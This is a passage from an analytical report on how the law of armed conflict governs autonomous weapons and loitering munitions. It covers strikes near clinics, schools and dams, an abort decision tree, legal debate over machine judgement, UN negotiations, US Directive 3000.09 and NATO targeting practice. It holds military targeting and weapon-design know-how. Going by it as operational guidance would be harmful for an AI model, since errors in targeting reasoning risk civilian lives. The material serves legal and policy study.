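A school is a civilian object with no special protection under the Protocol. If troops turn it into a firing position, it can become a military objective straight away, though the attacker still has the general duty to warn civilians when circumstances permit. Hospitals, monuments and dams keep their protection for longer, and each has its own conditions for losing it.

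A hospital or clinic loses its protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning must be ignored. Article 13 lists things that do not count as harmful acts, such as staff carrying light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, armed sentries, rifles taken from the wounded, and soldiers who are there as patients. If a weapon's camera detects a man with a rifle at a hospital gate, his presence alone therefore does not change the hospital's status.

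The Protocol invites the parties to notify each other of where their fixed medical units are, but a unit is protected even if no notice was given. It also doesn't need to display an emblem to be protected, though an emblem makes it easier to recognise. Civilian clinics do generally need recognition or authorisation from a party to the conflict to be protected as medical units. An emergency room that a doctor opens in a cellar may have neither, but the cellar is still a civilian object and the wounded inside are protected in their own right.

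The 1954 Hague Convention forbids hostile acts against cultural property, such as important monuments and museums, except where military necessity imperatively requires them. Its 1999 Protocol limits that exception to property that has become a military objective through its function, and only when no feasible alternative offers a similar military advantage. The commander of a battalion or larger force must normally make the decision, and must give advance warning when circumstances permit. Article 7 of the Protocol repeats the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, and extends it to attacks on other targets that would cause excessive incidental damage to cultural property. Expected damage to a museum next to a launcher therefore counts against attacking the launcher, even if no one could be hurt. The United States has joined the 1954 Convention but not the 1999 Protocol.

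Article 56 of Additional Protocol I bans attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack may release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The ban extends to other military objectives at or near them. The exceptions apply only when the site or objective gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. A launcher that parks on a dam for one afternoon would be very unlikely to qualify. The ban applies whether or not the losses would be excessive, so even a very valuable target doesn't justify the strike. The United States rejects this rule and applies ordinary proportionality, and Britain and France made reservations to it.

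**People who surrender or are wounded.** Article 41 forbids attacks on enemies who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The ICRC doubts that a weapon can recognise such people reliably, since a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to aim it may look much the same to a sensor. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that people surrendering must make their intention clear, and that machines can already recognise gestures such as raised hands. It also argues that a wounded soldier who keeps fighting remains a lawful target, and that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, which differs between infantry in a trench, who may hear a man screaming, and a helicopter crew, who cannot.

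That standard is fair to a helicopter crew, who must act on what they can see, but it is less convincing as a defence of a designer who had months to choose the sensors. The dispute also matters less for weapons aimed at equipment. In the opening flight, the launcher is the target. The proportionality rule refers only to civilians, so by its wording, harm to a surrendering crew beside the truck does not count. Lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded soldiers near a target should count.

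### A decision tree

The ICRC's casebook lists the tests for an attack in order: the weapon must be lawful, the target must be lawful, the harm must not be excessive, and the attacker must take all feasible precautions. The decision tree below starts after launch and follows the same order, except that it checks special protection first because that protection can forbid a strike even on a military objective.

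1. Could the strike damage a dam, dyke or nuclear power station and release forces that would cause severe civilian losses? If so, cancel, unless an exception in Article 56 applies. (A state that rejects Article 56 deals with this at step 5.)
2. Is the thing at the aim point a medical unit or cultural property? If so, stop, unless its protection has ended under its own rules, including any warning.
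3. Is it a military objective at this moment? If not, or if it is a normally civilian object and doubt about its use remains, cancel.
4. If the targets are people, are they surrendering or unable to defend themselves? If so, cancel.
5. Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? If so, suspend the attack if that may change in time, and otherwise cancel.
6. Would waiting, or striking from another direction, reduce the harm without giving up the military advantage? If so, do that.
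7. Otherwise the attacker may continue.

The last step of the decision tree permits a strike but does not require it, because nothing in this body of law obliges an attacker to carry out a lawful strike. A designer can therefore always make the weapon more cautious than the tree.

Suppose the aim point is a school that the target data describe as a barracks, as in effect happened at Minab, and the camera shows children. The attack fails at step 3, and the weapon must abort. Continuing would be lawful only if good information showed that troops were using the building and that hitting it would bring a definite military advantage. The expected harm to any children still inside would then have to be weighed at step 5.

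**An unlisted clinic beside a lawful target.** The aim point is a truck-mounted launcher across the road from the clinic. The clinic is protected even though it is on no list, but special protection stops an attack under Article 57(2)(b) only when the objective itself has it, so the strike reaches step 5. Continuing may well be lawful if the launcher is about to fire on a town and the blast would probably break the clinic's windows, but it probably isn't if fragments would go through a full ward. If the truck seems likely to drive on in a few minutes, step 6 requires the weapon to wait.

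Firing at the enemy from a hospital is plainly a harmful act, but the hospital keeps its protection until a warning has gone unheeded. A munition in flight usually can't give a warning, so it should pause while people on the ground give one, or abort if nobody can. If the warning goes unheeded, the strike may lawfully continue, provided it also passes the remaining steps with the patients counted. The American manual allows troops under heavy fire from a hospital to shoot back in self-defence without a warning. That exception exists for soldiers in danger, so a munition with nobody on board can't rely on it to protect itself.

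**An ambulance driving into the blast area.** Medical vehicles have the same protection as mobile medical units, but the launcher is still the target. The step 5 estimate must include expected harm to the crew and any civilian patients. If that harm would be excessive, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attack to be cancelled or suspended. If it would not be excessive, step 6 will usually require a pause, because an ambulance crosses a blast area in seconds and the launcher will probably still be there afterward. In that case, continuing is lawful only if the rockets are about to fire and even a short delay would defeat the purpose of the strike. If the ambulance appears after the last abort point, the strike does not breach the duty to cancel, as may have been true of the first bomb at Grdelica. The people who launched it may still be at fault if they should have foreseen the traffic.

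Whether a museum used as a store is a military objective depends on what it holds. Under the usual test, which Schmitt (2026) sets out in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a museum storing artillery shells would normally qualify, while one storing only paintings would not. Even if it holds shells, a state bound by the 1999 Protocol must show that it has no feasible alternative, and a sufficiently senior commander must decide. A weapon that comes across the museum during a search must therefore stop, unless that commander has already considered this particular museum and approved the attack, and nothing relevant has changed since, in which case the museum would have been in the target data.

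### Does the weapon have to be recallable?

Artillery shells and many guided missiles cannot be recalled once fired, and no treaty bans shells for that reason. So Article 57(2)(b) can hardly contain a general ban on weapons that cannot be stopped. The words "everything feasible" in the customary rule and Britain's reference to a practical possibility both suggest a duty to use whatever means of stopping exist. This fits the broader argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons. For example, it argues that using an anti-tank weapon that might mistake construction vehicles for tanks could still be lawful if it were the most discriminating weapon available and the risk to civilians did not outweigh the military gain.

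But a shell is a poor comparison for a loitering munition. If a shell is in the air for forty seconds, the gunner's information is forty seconds older when the shell lands. If a loitering munition searches for forty minutes before it strikes, the officer's information is forty minutes older, and the officer never knew exactly where the strike would fall.

The ICRC derives two requirements from this problem. One concerns the choice of weapon, and the argument for it is strong because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) already governs that choice. If the attacker could feasibly use another weapon that would let a human intervene and so reduce civilian harm, the attacker may have to choose it. The speed of an autonomous weapon does not excuse the attacker from taking a precaution that a slower weapon would have allowed.

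The other requirement is about design. The ICRC maintains that users must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, and that a weapon without this feature needs an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup that deactivates it. This requirement is harder to find in existing law. States that wanted such mechanisms have generally written them into treaties. A 1907 convention requires unanchored naval contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control, and some later treaties on mines and cluster munitions also require self-destruction or self-deactivation. The ICRC wants a new treaty to include its requirement. It reasonably explains that states disagree about what the present rules demand and need a common text, but it also concedes that many governments don't yet accept the obligation.

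The law therefore requires a munition to be recallable in some attacks but not others. A munition that searches empty sea for a warship for ten minutes need not be recallable, because its user can judge before launch that any strike will be lawful. An officer could hardly make that judgement about a munition that searches the edge of a town for forty minutes. If a recallable munition is available, the duty to choose the less harmful means will usually require the officer to use it. If none is available, the officer can either narrow the search until the judgement becomes possible or not launch. A detector that automatically aborts the strike would reduce the risk, but in the ICRC's view it does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

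## Whether a machine may make the legal judgement

Suppose the munition from the first flight finds its launcher across the road from a clinic that isn't on any list. Its software recognises the clinic from the ambulances outside and a red crescent on the roof, but the radio link is down and no human operator knows the clinic is there. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attack to stop once it "becomes apparent" that the civilian harm would be excessive, but does not specify to whom it must be apparent.

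The drafters had human attackers in mind. According to a 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, cited by Sari, those who launch an attack have separate duties from those who plan it because the planners' observations might prove partly wrong or the situation might have changed since. A pilot over the target could notice either. When a munition has lost its link, nobody is in the pilot's position, and the new information is only in the munition's memory.

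If only a person's knowledge counts, an attacker could avoid responsibility by using weapons that don't report what they detect. The law could prevent this by holding the people who set up the munition responsible. It could also treat whatever the munition detects as known to the attacker, just as an army can't deny knowing what its scouts have seen. But then the software's detection would have a legal effect, and it would be easy to go further and let the software decide what follows from it.

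When the clinic is beside the target, someone also has to judge whether the harm to the patients would be excessive compared with the value of destroying the launcher. Detecting the clinic with a camera doesn't settle that question. Lawyers disagree about whether software may make this or any other legal judgement in an attack.

### Judging every possible strike before launch

The ICRC wants people to judge every possible strike before activation. It argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose human judgement about a particular situation, because states and armed groups are abstractions and the law works only through what people decide and do. Since nobody intervenes after activation, that judgement must also cover reasonably foreseeable changes in the situation, and people can make it only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

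Of the limits the ICRC wants in a treaty on autonomous weapons, the most important here is that they attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A hotel's status can change after the weapon is activated, so a judgement made at activation may be wrong by the time of the strike. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, limit the area, duration and scale of each operation, and allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

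A further ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to firing blind. Its main concern is software that keeps learning after activation, because the weapon would have changed since the officer assessed it. The ICRC has similar doubts about large swarms, whose combined behaviour may be predictable only as a set of probabilities.

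The launcher in the example passes the test for targets because it is military by nature, but the town fails the test for surroundings. The ICRC's proposed treaty would therefore bar the officer from sending the munition there.

The ICRC lets machines perform technical tasks but not make legal judgements. Sari objects that this distinction fails, because when the munition classifies a shape as a launcher, it also determines whether that object belongs to a class the officer declared lawful to attack. The officer could not have determined this beforehand, because he had no particular object in front of him. Sari concludes that anyone who bars machines from legal assessments must either drop the absolute bar or hold that no autonomous weapon can ever comply with the law, a position the ICRC does not take.

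This is a good objection, though it is weaker at sea than over a town. If an officer sends a weapon after one type of warship in an empty stretch of ocean, his judgement about the type leaves very little to judge about each ship. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only in conditions like these. Even there, the weapon has to tell a warship from a merchant vessel, and the ICRC's argument relies on calling that a technical task.

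### A duty that stays open after launch

Sari holds that the duty to verify continues after launch, because the operator does not yet have a specific object to verify when activating the weapon. He reads the treaty's phrase "the objectives to be attacked" as referring to particular people and objects. Case law supports this reading. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

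National manuals also support a continuing duty. The Danish and Norwegian manuals, for instance, require reassessment until the attack, even when the target is on an approved list.

Sari then examines who performs each of the four components of verification in two weapons, the Harpy and the SPICE-250. The Harpy is the radar-hunting munition on which the first flight was modelled. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, with software that learns what a type of target looks like. An operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target before release, so Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

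| Component | Harpy | SPICE-250, used autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar emissions in its area | The weapon searches its area with a camera and finds candidates |
| Assessing reliability | The weapon compares each emission with a library, to a level of certainty that people set | The weapon compares each candidate with learned features, to a level of certainty that people set |
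| Deciding legal status | People decide before launch that hostile radars are lawful targets | People decide before launch which classes are lawful targets |
| Identifying the individual object | The weapon does this by the emission that defines the class | The weapon does this by learned features, ranks the candidates and tracks the one it chooses |

People decide the legal status in both columns, but the last row of the table does not show how much harder the SPICE-250's task is than the Harpy's. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by the emission that puts it in the class of lawful targets. The SPICE-250 has to infer from a shape that an object is a self-propelled gun, and a construction vehicle might have a similar shape. The bomb can also fail at tracking, because it must still be following the same vehicle when it strikes. Sari accepts that if the bomb's software also adjusted the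 target profiles or the required level of certainty by itself, it would be partly remaking the legal classification. The munition in the example uses a camera, so it has the SPICE-250's problems.

The four components establish whether the launcher is a lawful target. The clinic matters only in the proportionality assessment that follows. Sari argues that this assessment also remains unfinished after launch, because nobody can estimate harm around a target that the weapon has not yet chosen. He sets out three ways to perform the remaining duties, including having the weapon disengage when it detects a risk to civilians. He reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not sophisticated enough to assess proportionality, and he does not suggest that software can simply take over that task.

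Sari is more willing to delegate verification. If people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. But a human check may delay an attack until its military advantage has almost disappeared. In that case, he thinks the law allows a weapon to perform all four components, as long as it can verify targets reliably enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

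The main weakness of Sari's exception is that it could easily become the normal case if a human check counts as infeasible whenever it is too slow, because armed forces often buy autonomous weapons for their speed. Under the ICRC's rule, speed does not excuse skipping a precaution that a slower weapon would have allowed. This is a better safeguard because the attacker must justify choosing the weapon as well as leaving out the human.

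Sari argues that a munition which holds its fire below a certain confidence score correctly applies the legal presumption of civilian status. He also rejects any fixed threshold of certainty, because the level required depends on the military advantage and the risk from a mistake. Both claims can be true only if the munition's threshold varies with these factors. A score high enough to attack a launcher in a desert may be far too low on a street with a clinic. The threshold will be higher there only if the software has detected the clinic or someone has set a high threshold for the whole town in advance.

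### Whether it matters who does the analysis

Several lawyers, whose arguments Sari collects, go further and argue that the rules require an analysis but do not specify who or what must perform it. William Boothby points out that Article 57(2) states its precautions in the passive voice, and he calls it "agnostic" about whether a human takes them. Tim McFarland finds no explicit requirement that a human carry out the targeting steps directly. Marco Sassòli accepts that all the rules address humans, but he thinks planners can comply from far away and long before the strike if they define the conditions for attack and make sure the machine has the information to apply them.

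On this view, software that reaches the conclusions the law demands is as acceptable as a staff officer who does so. If the software detects the clinic, the clinic's presence has become apparent for legal purposes, because the software is doing the task the rule was written for. Sari largely agrees, but his claim that verification stays open after launch does not depend on this view. A government could accept that claim and still insist that a human complete the verification.

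Damian Copeland, another lawyer whom Sari cites, objects that the Protocol uses words such as "recognise" and "doubt", which clearly refer to human thought. A state might therefore require humans to perform or directly control the functions that those words govern. Sari replies that the presumption about doubt only prescribes what to do when there is too little information, and a machine can do that by not firing.

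His reply is convincing for recognition but doesn't help much with proportionality. Engineers can test whether software recognises clinics because they can collect pictures for which they know the right answer, but they have no such answers for whether civilian harm is "excessive". Two experienced commanders may disagree about whether destroying one launcher justifies sending fragments through a ward with six patients, and even if they agreed, that wouldn't show they were right. If the software only has to judge as well as the law expects of a commander, somebody still has to show that it does, and there is no accepted way to show this for proportionality.

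### Unlawful from the moment of launch

Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti reach the opposite conclusion in a 2016 book chapter, *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare*. As Sari summarises it, they argue that the law of armed conflict requires an attacker to exercise discretion, which automated systems cannot do. On their view, nobody else can exercise it after activation, so using an autonomous weapon is unlawful however carefully its user prepares.

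Lieblich and Benvenisti share the ICRC's premise that machines cannot make these judgements. But the ICRC thinks an officer can make them in advance under strict enough limits, while Lieblich and Benvenisti think a decision taken in advance cannot replace discretion in the actual situation. The dilemma that Sari poses for the ICRC does not apply to them because they accept the conclusion the ICRC wants to avoid.

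Their argument would prohibit too much, including the Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that defends ships. It has been in service since 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. The gun detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without operator input during the engagement. When a missile is approaching a warship on the open sea, there is hardly anything to exercise discretion about, so it is hard to see what a legal ban on automatic fire would achieve. A defender of the argument could exempt such cases and apply it only where the surroundings call for judgement, but that would turn it into an argument for limits on use, which the ICRC already makes.

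### The clinic under each position

If no link is available and the munition has recognised the clinic across the road, none of the four positions gives it a reason to continue the strike. For the ICRC, only people may judge that an attack is lawful, but a munition can abort without making that judgement, although an automatic abort does not relieve the officer of his own duties. For Sari and for those who think it doesn't matter who does the analysis, an abort is a proper way to act on doubt. On Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, the launch was wrong, but an abort at least prevents further harm.

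They disagree about whether the munition may continue the strike. On the ICRC's view, the strike could be lawful only if the officer had already judged that hitting a launcher beside a clinic would be lawful anywhere in the rectangle. He did not know about this clinic, but he knew that he was searching the edge of a town and that towns have clinics. Under Sari's account, the question of excessive harm arose when the munition chose the truck. Someone still has to answer it, and with the link down and no software able to do so, the munition cannot lawfully continue. The lawyers who care only about the quality of the analysis would let it continue if its weighing met the legal standard, but nobody can yet show that it does. Lieblich and Benvenisti would not let it continue under any conditions.

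With today's software, the four positions lead to almost the same result for the clinic, but they differ in practice over the launch. Sari's account could allow the officer to send a munition that dependably disengages near civilians over the town, while the ICRC would keep it away from the town altogether. A designer who builds an automatic abort does not have to take sides, but one who lets the munition weigh the harm and continue is relying on a minority of the legal arguments and on a capability that is hard to prove.

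### What governments have agreed

Governments have argued over the same question in the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, whose working draft, known as the rolling text, went through many versions. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) included a ban on making civilians the object of attack with such weapons. It also included a rule against states acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law, except for the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures.

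The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, says that autonomous weapons "must" only be used in accordance with the law of armed conflict. The earlier wording was "may", and all delegations supported the change. Paragraph 12 calls for human judgement and control to uphold compliance, at a level that depends on the operation and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. It adds that this does not imply constant direct human control, so the paragraph by itself does not rule out a munition that flies out of radio contact. The ICRC, however, wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time.

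The provision closest to the dispute is paragraph 12A, under which states should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, which includes "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". According to Sari, this may mean that a human must answer for the assessment, though software could carry out parts of it, or that only a human may make it. The chair's commentary does not resolve the ambiguity. Paragraph 18 settles the narrower point that states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines.

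States also disagree about the legal force of the requirement. The chair had moved it to a separate part of the draft and described it as a means of securing compliance, not an obligation under existing law. Several delegations still complained that it was vague and that states understood it differently. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record in September that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard. If that is right, an officer who launches a munition without meaningful human control breaks the law only if the attack breaks some other rule.

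Campaigners wanted a prohibition instead. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the December draft listed ways to preserve human control but did not clearly forbid weapons that inherently lack it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records the same demand from one delegation. Human Rights Watch also wanted the group to restore a deleted passage requiring effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. The June version applies those four adjectives to the weapon's critical functions instead, and says only that the functions "should" have these qualities.

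In an August working paper, the ICRC called the draft elements a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations. It still wanted any binding instrument to ban weapons that target people directly and to restrict targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's whole case for judging strikes in advance depends on that second restriction, which the draft lacks.

The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September, as the chair of the preparatory meeting noted in a UN transcript. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Before the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening those negotiations.

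UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026, but the conference, planned for 16 to 20 November, ended on the 21st with only an agreement to "elaborate" the instrument mentioned earlier. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives 2028 as the deadline for that instrument. The convention's 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so a single government can stop a proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists accused the United States as well of resisting stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half full or half empty.

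A state that buys such a munition before 2028 will therefore have to decide for itself whether "by a human" means that a person must make the legal assessment or only be accountable for it.

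## What military rules and existing weapons prescribe

Few armed forces have published rules on what an autonomous weapon should do when it meets something unexpected. The most detailed public text is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which was first issued in 2012 and whose current version took effect in January 2023. It would require the munition in the opening example to stop or get operator input because of the school, but only if somebody had set the right limit before launch.

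### The American rule on time and area

The directive calls for enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had the same rule for time but did not mention area.

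If the launcher drives out of the rectangle while the munition is following it, or if the munition cannot finish within forty minutes, the munition must abort or request human input. The default under this rule is to abort, because that is the only option left if nobody answers.

The rule doesn't protect the school, because the munition finds its launcher inside the rectangle after twelve minutes, within the limits on area and time. An officer could set a further constraint, because the rule also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". For example, he could forbid any strike with more than two people within fifty metres of the target, and a munition that counted twenty would then have to stop or request instructions. But the directive doesn't require him to set such a constraint, and the constraint would be useless on a munition that cannot detect people.

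A more relevant provision requires three senior officials to verify, before development begins, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". This check was not on the 2012 list. The provision does not specify how to account for those risks. A detector for children would presumably count, and a plan to use the weapon only over open sea might too.

The directive is meant to reduce "unintended engagements", but it is also unclear whether a strike on a mislabelled school counts as one. The 2012 version defined the term as force resulting in damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 version changed this to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the new wording seems to drop unintended harm to bystanders, though a Pentagon official told a briefing that the aim was to broaden the definition. The objection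 is overstated, since the new wording still includes unacceptable collateral damage. Read literally, though, the definition might not cover a wrong label, because an officer who orders a strike on a mislabelled school intends to hit that building and is mistaken only about what it is. Engineers who test only for unintended engagements could therefore overlook this error.

The directive also does not set an acceptable rate of error. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. That is reasonable, since a weapon that always aborts is useless, but someone else has to decide what level is acceptable.

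American policy requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording is deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon operates. The policy doesn't require a human to approve every strike, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in the policy.

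The main safeguard is therefore the senior review, which most new autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. Supervised defences against incoming attacks on bases, ships and vehicles are exempt if they fire only at equipment. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. The 2012 version did not let this waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version drops that limit, but a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews. It is hard to tell how often weapons go through the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that no weapon had yet been required to.

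### When the link drops

The 2012 directive had an explicit rule for lost communications, but it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons. These engage only targets that an operator has selected. If one on an uncrewed aircraft lost communications, it was not to select and engage other targets by itself.

The 2023 version omits that sentence but keeps some of its effect. Semi-autonomous weapons are now exempt from the senior review only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when a jammer cuts the link is therefore allowed, but only with senior approval.

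Neither version covers an autonomous munition that loses its link while paused. It must abort if it paused because the strike would have broken a constraint. But if it paused because its software noticed an unlisted school, and nobody had set a constraint about schools, the directive sets no default response and leaves the choice to the designer. The directive still requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the law, and Article 57 will forbid some of these strikes.

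Just Security describes a related gap in the directive. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that a scout aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive allows an operator to select a particular formation, but it does not specify whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. This matters for civilians because the tanks may well have taken cover in a village.

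### A revision that is overdue

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive on 5 June, with a 90-day deadline that passed in early September. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to design against.

The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A munition out of radio contact probably could not meet that definition during its flight. The memorandum also prohibits any company from being able to disable or materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer could therefore build in an automatic abort near schools, but could not add one later through a software update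 without that approval.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week later to warn about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants firmer rules in law. Its June draft of the annual defence bill would require that operators can supervise these weapons and have a way to intervene or terminate, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also need fail-safes that enable manual control and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. In this report's opening example, such a record could have revealed the children, provided the munition transmitted it before impact. The draft would also create a repository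 of failures and near misses. Engineers might learn as much from a strike that a munition aborted at the last moment as from one that went wrong.

### NATO's checks before a strike

A headquarters has several chances to notice the school. NATO's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, separates deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about in advance, from dynamic targeting, for those that turn up during an operation. The launcher falls under dynamic targeting, where the usual steps are to find the target, fix its position, track it, "target" it, engage it and assess the result.

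The fourth step, "target", contains most of the protection for civilians. In it, staff compare the position with the no-strike and restricted lists, confirm positive identification, estimate the civilian harm, choose a weapon and get approval from someone authorized to give it. The munition finds, fixes, tracks and engages the launcher by itself. People carried out the "target" step before launch, and only for launchers in general, so nobody checks what is next to the particular launcher it attacks.

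The restricted list is relevant to the school. It covers lawful targets with conditions attached, for example that aircraft may strike them only at night or only with a small warhead. The launcher is also a lawful target, and the problem is where it is parked. A munition could carry such conditions, and under the American directive they would count as constraints that it must meet or else stop.

NATO estimates collateral damage with a method close to the American one, which has five levels. The analyst starts with a circle around the aim point, extending as far as the weapon's dangerous effects reach, and looks for civilian or protected objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate can end there. Otherwise the analyst refines it by considering the type of weapon, then the particular warhead and fuze, then the direction of attack and any walls that would absorb the blast. At the fifth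 level, the analyst estimates casualties from the size of the affected area and the number of people per square metre typical for the type of building and time of day.

That last calculation depends on how the long building is labelled. Suppose 400 square metres of it lie within the dangerous area. If it is labelled a warehouse, and warehouses typically hold one person per 100 square metres, the analyst expects four people to be at risk. If it is labelled a school, and schools in session hold one person per five square metres, the analyst expects 80. (Both densities are invented.) The arithmetic is correct either way, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss a wrong label.

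The American method also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and passers-by. An estimate made before launch would therefore omit the families who ran into an empty warehouse ten minutes later, so someone watching at the time of the strike has to notice them.

### How a crew handles the same surprise

In a crewed aircraft that person is usually the pilot, a sensor operator or a controller on the ground. When aircraft attack close to friendly troops, American and NATO procedures normally forbid the crew to release a weapon until the controller says "cleared hot" for each attack, so the crew holds fire if it hears nothing. The controller can end the run at any point by calling "abort" three times, and the crew can break off without anyone's permission.

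Under a looser form of control, the controller says "cleared to engage", and the crew may then attack several targets within stated limits without asking again. The attack goes on unless the controller calls an abort. An autonomous weapon with a supervisor works in roughly the same way. If it loses its link, it is like a crew with this clearance and a broken radio, still cleared to attack but unable to receive an abort.

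Rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when and how it may attack, add more checks that can stop an attack. They may require positive identification by a particular means, or require a higher commander to decide when the estimate of civilian deaths exceeds a set number. As a last resort, crews that guide a missile with a laser can move the laser spot, and the missile with it, to empty ground if a civilian walks into view after release. British drone crews call this "shift cold". It works only while the missile can still turn, and it may already have been too late for that when the train appeared at Grdelica.

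A crew doesn't need a list of schools to call off an attack on one. A pilot who sees children in a yard can turn away first and explain later, even if the briefing mentioned only a warehouse. An engineer who wants a munition to do the same has to decide in advance what should make it turn away. But people also defer to each other, which can lead them to dismiss their own doubts. At Kunduz, a controller who could not see the hospital talked the crew out of theirs. Nobody can overrule a munition's automatic abort unless its designer has provided an override.

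### Britain, NATO and Australia

Other published policies mostly describe how people should be involved, not what the weapon should do. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, collects the main wordings. The British defence ministry's November 2024 rules require "appropriate human oversight", and its wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles for military AI call for appropriate judgement and care, and for clear human responsibility.

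British policy accepts that human involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Setting limits beforehand would be enough for a munition that flies out of contact over the edge of a town, provided the limits were good enough. That would depend on whether anyone had set a limit that encountering a school would trigger, a question the American directive leaves open.

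Australia's stated position has been more permissive. It was not among the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN expert group in September 2025. In a 2019 paper for the same group, it argued that control comes from a whole system of legal reviews, training, targeting procedures and orders, most of which take effect before a weapon is launched. That view has considerable merit, but all of those layers existed in some form at Belgrade and Kunduz, and all of them come before the munition's camera picks up the yard.

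A designer could write the American rule on time and area into software as it stands, unlike any of these formulas. This makes the rule more useful to designers than its critics tend to acknowledge.

### What fielded weapons do

According to its maker, the Harpy breaks off its dive and resumes searching, with no human involved, if the target radar stops transmitting. This suggests that an automatic abort late in an attack is practical, at least for a slow munition with fuel to spare. But this abort depends on losing the target, so it would not stop the Harpy from attacking a radar that keeps transmitting from beside a school.

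Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005, can search an area for armoured vehicles with its own radar. According to its maker, it destroys itself if it finds none inside the area the crew has set. The missile therefore had something like the American directive's limit on area years before the directive included one. For Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force bought a version that also had laser guidance, because the rules of engagement there required a person to pick out each target.

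Several loitering munitions rely on the operator to abort a strike. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" that lets the operator call off a strike and attack again later. According to Just Security, operators of earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 had to give up control at the final dive, and the munition could keep pursuing a selected target after losing its link. If so, operators could not use the wave-off during the dive, when the picture was clearest.

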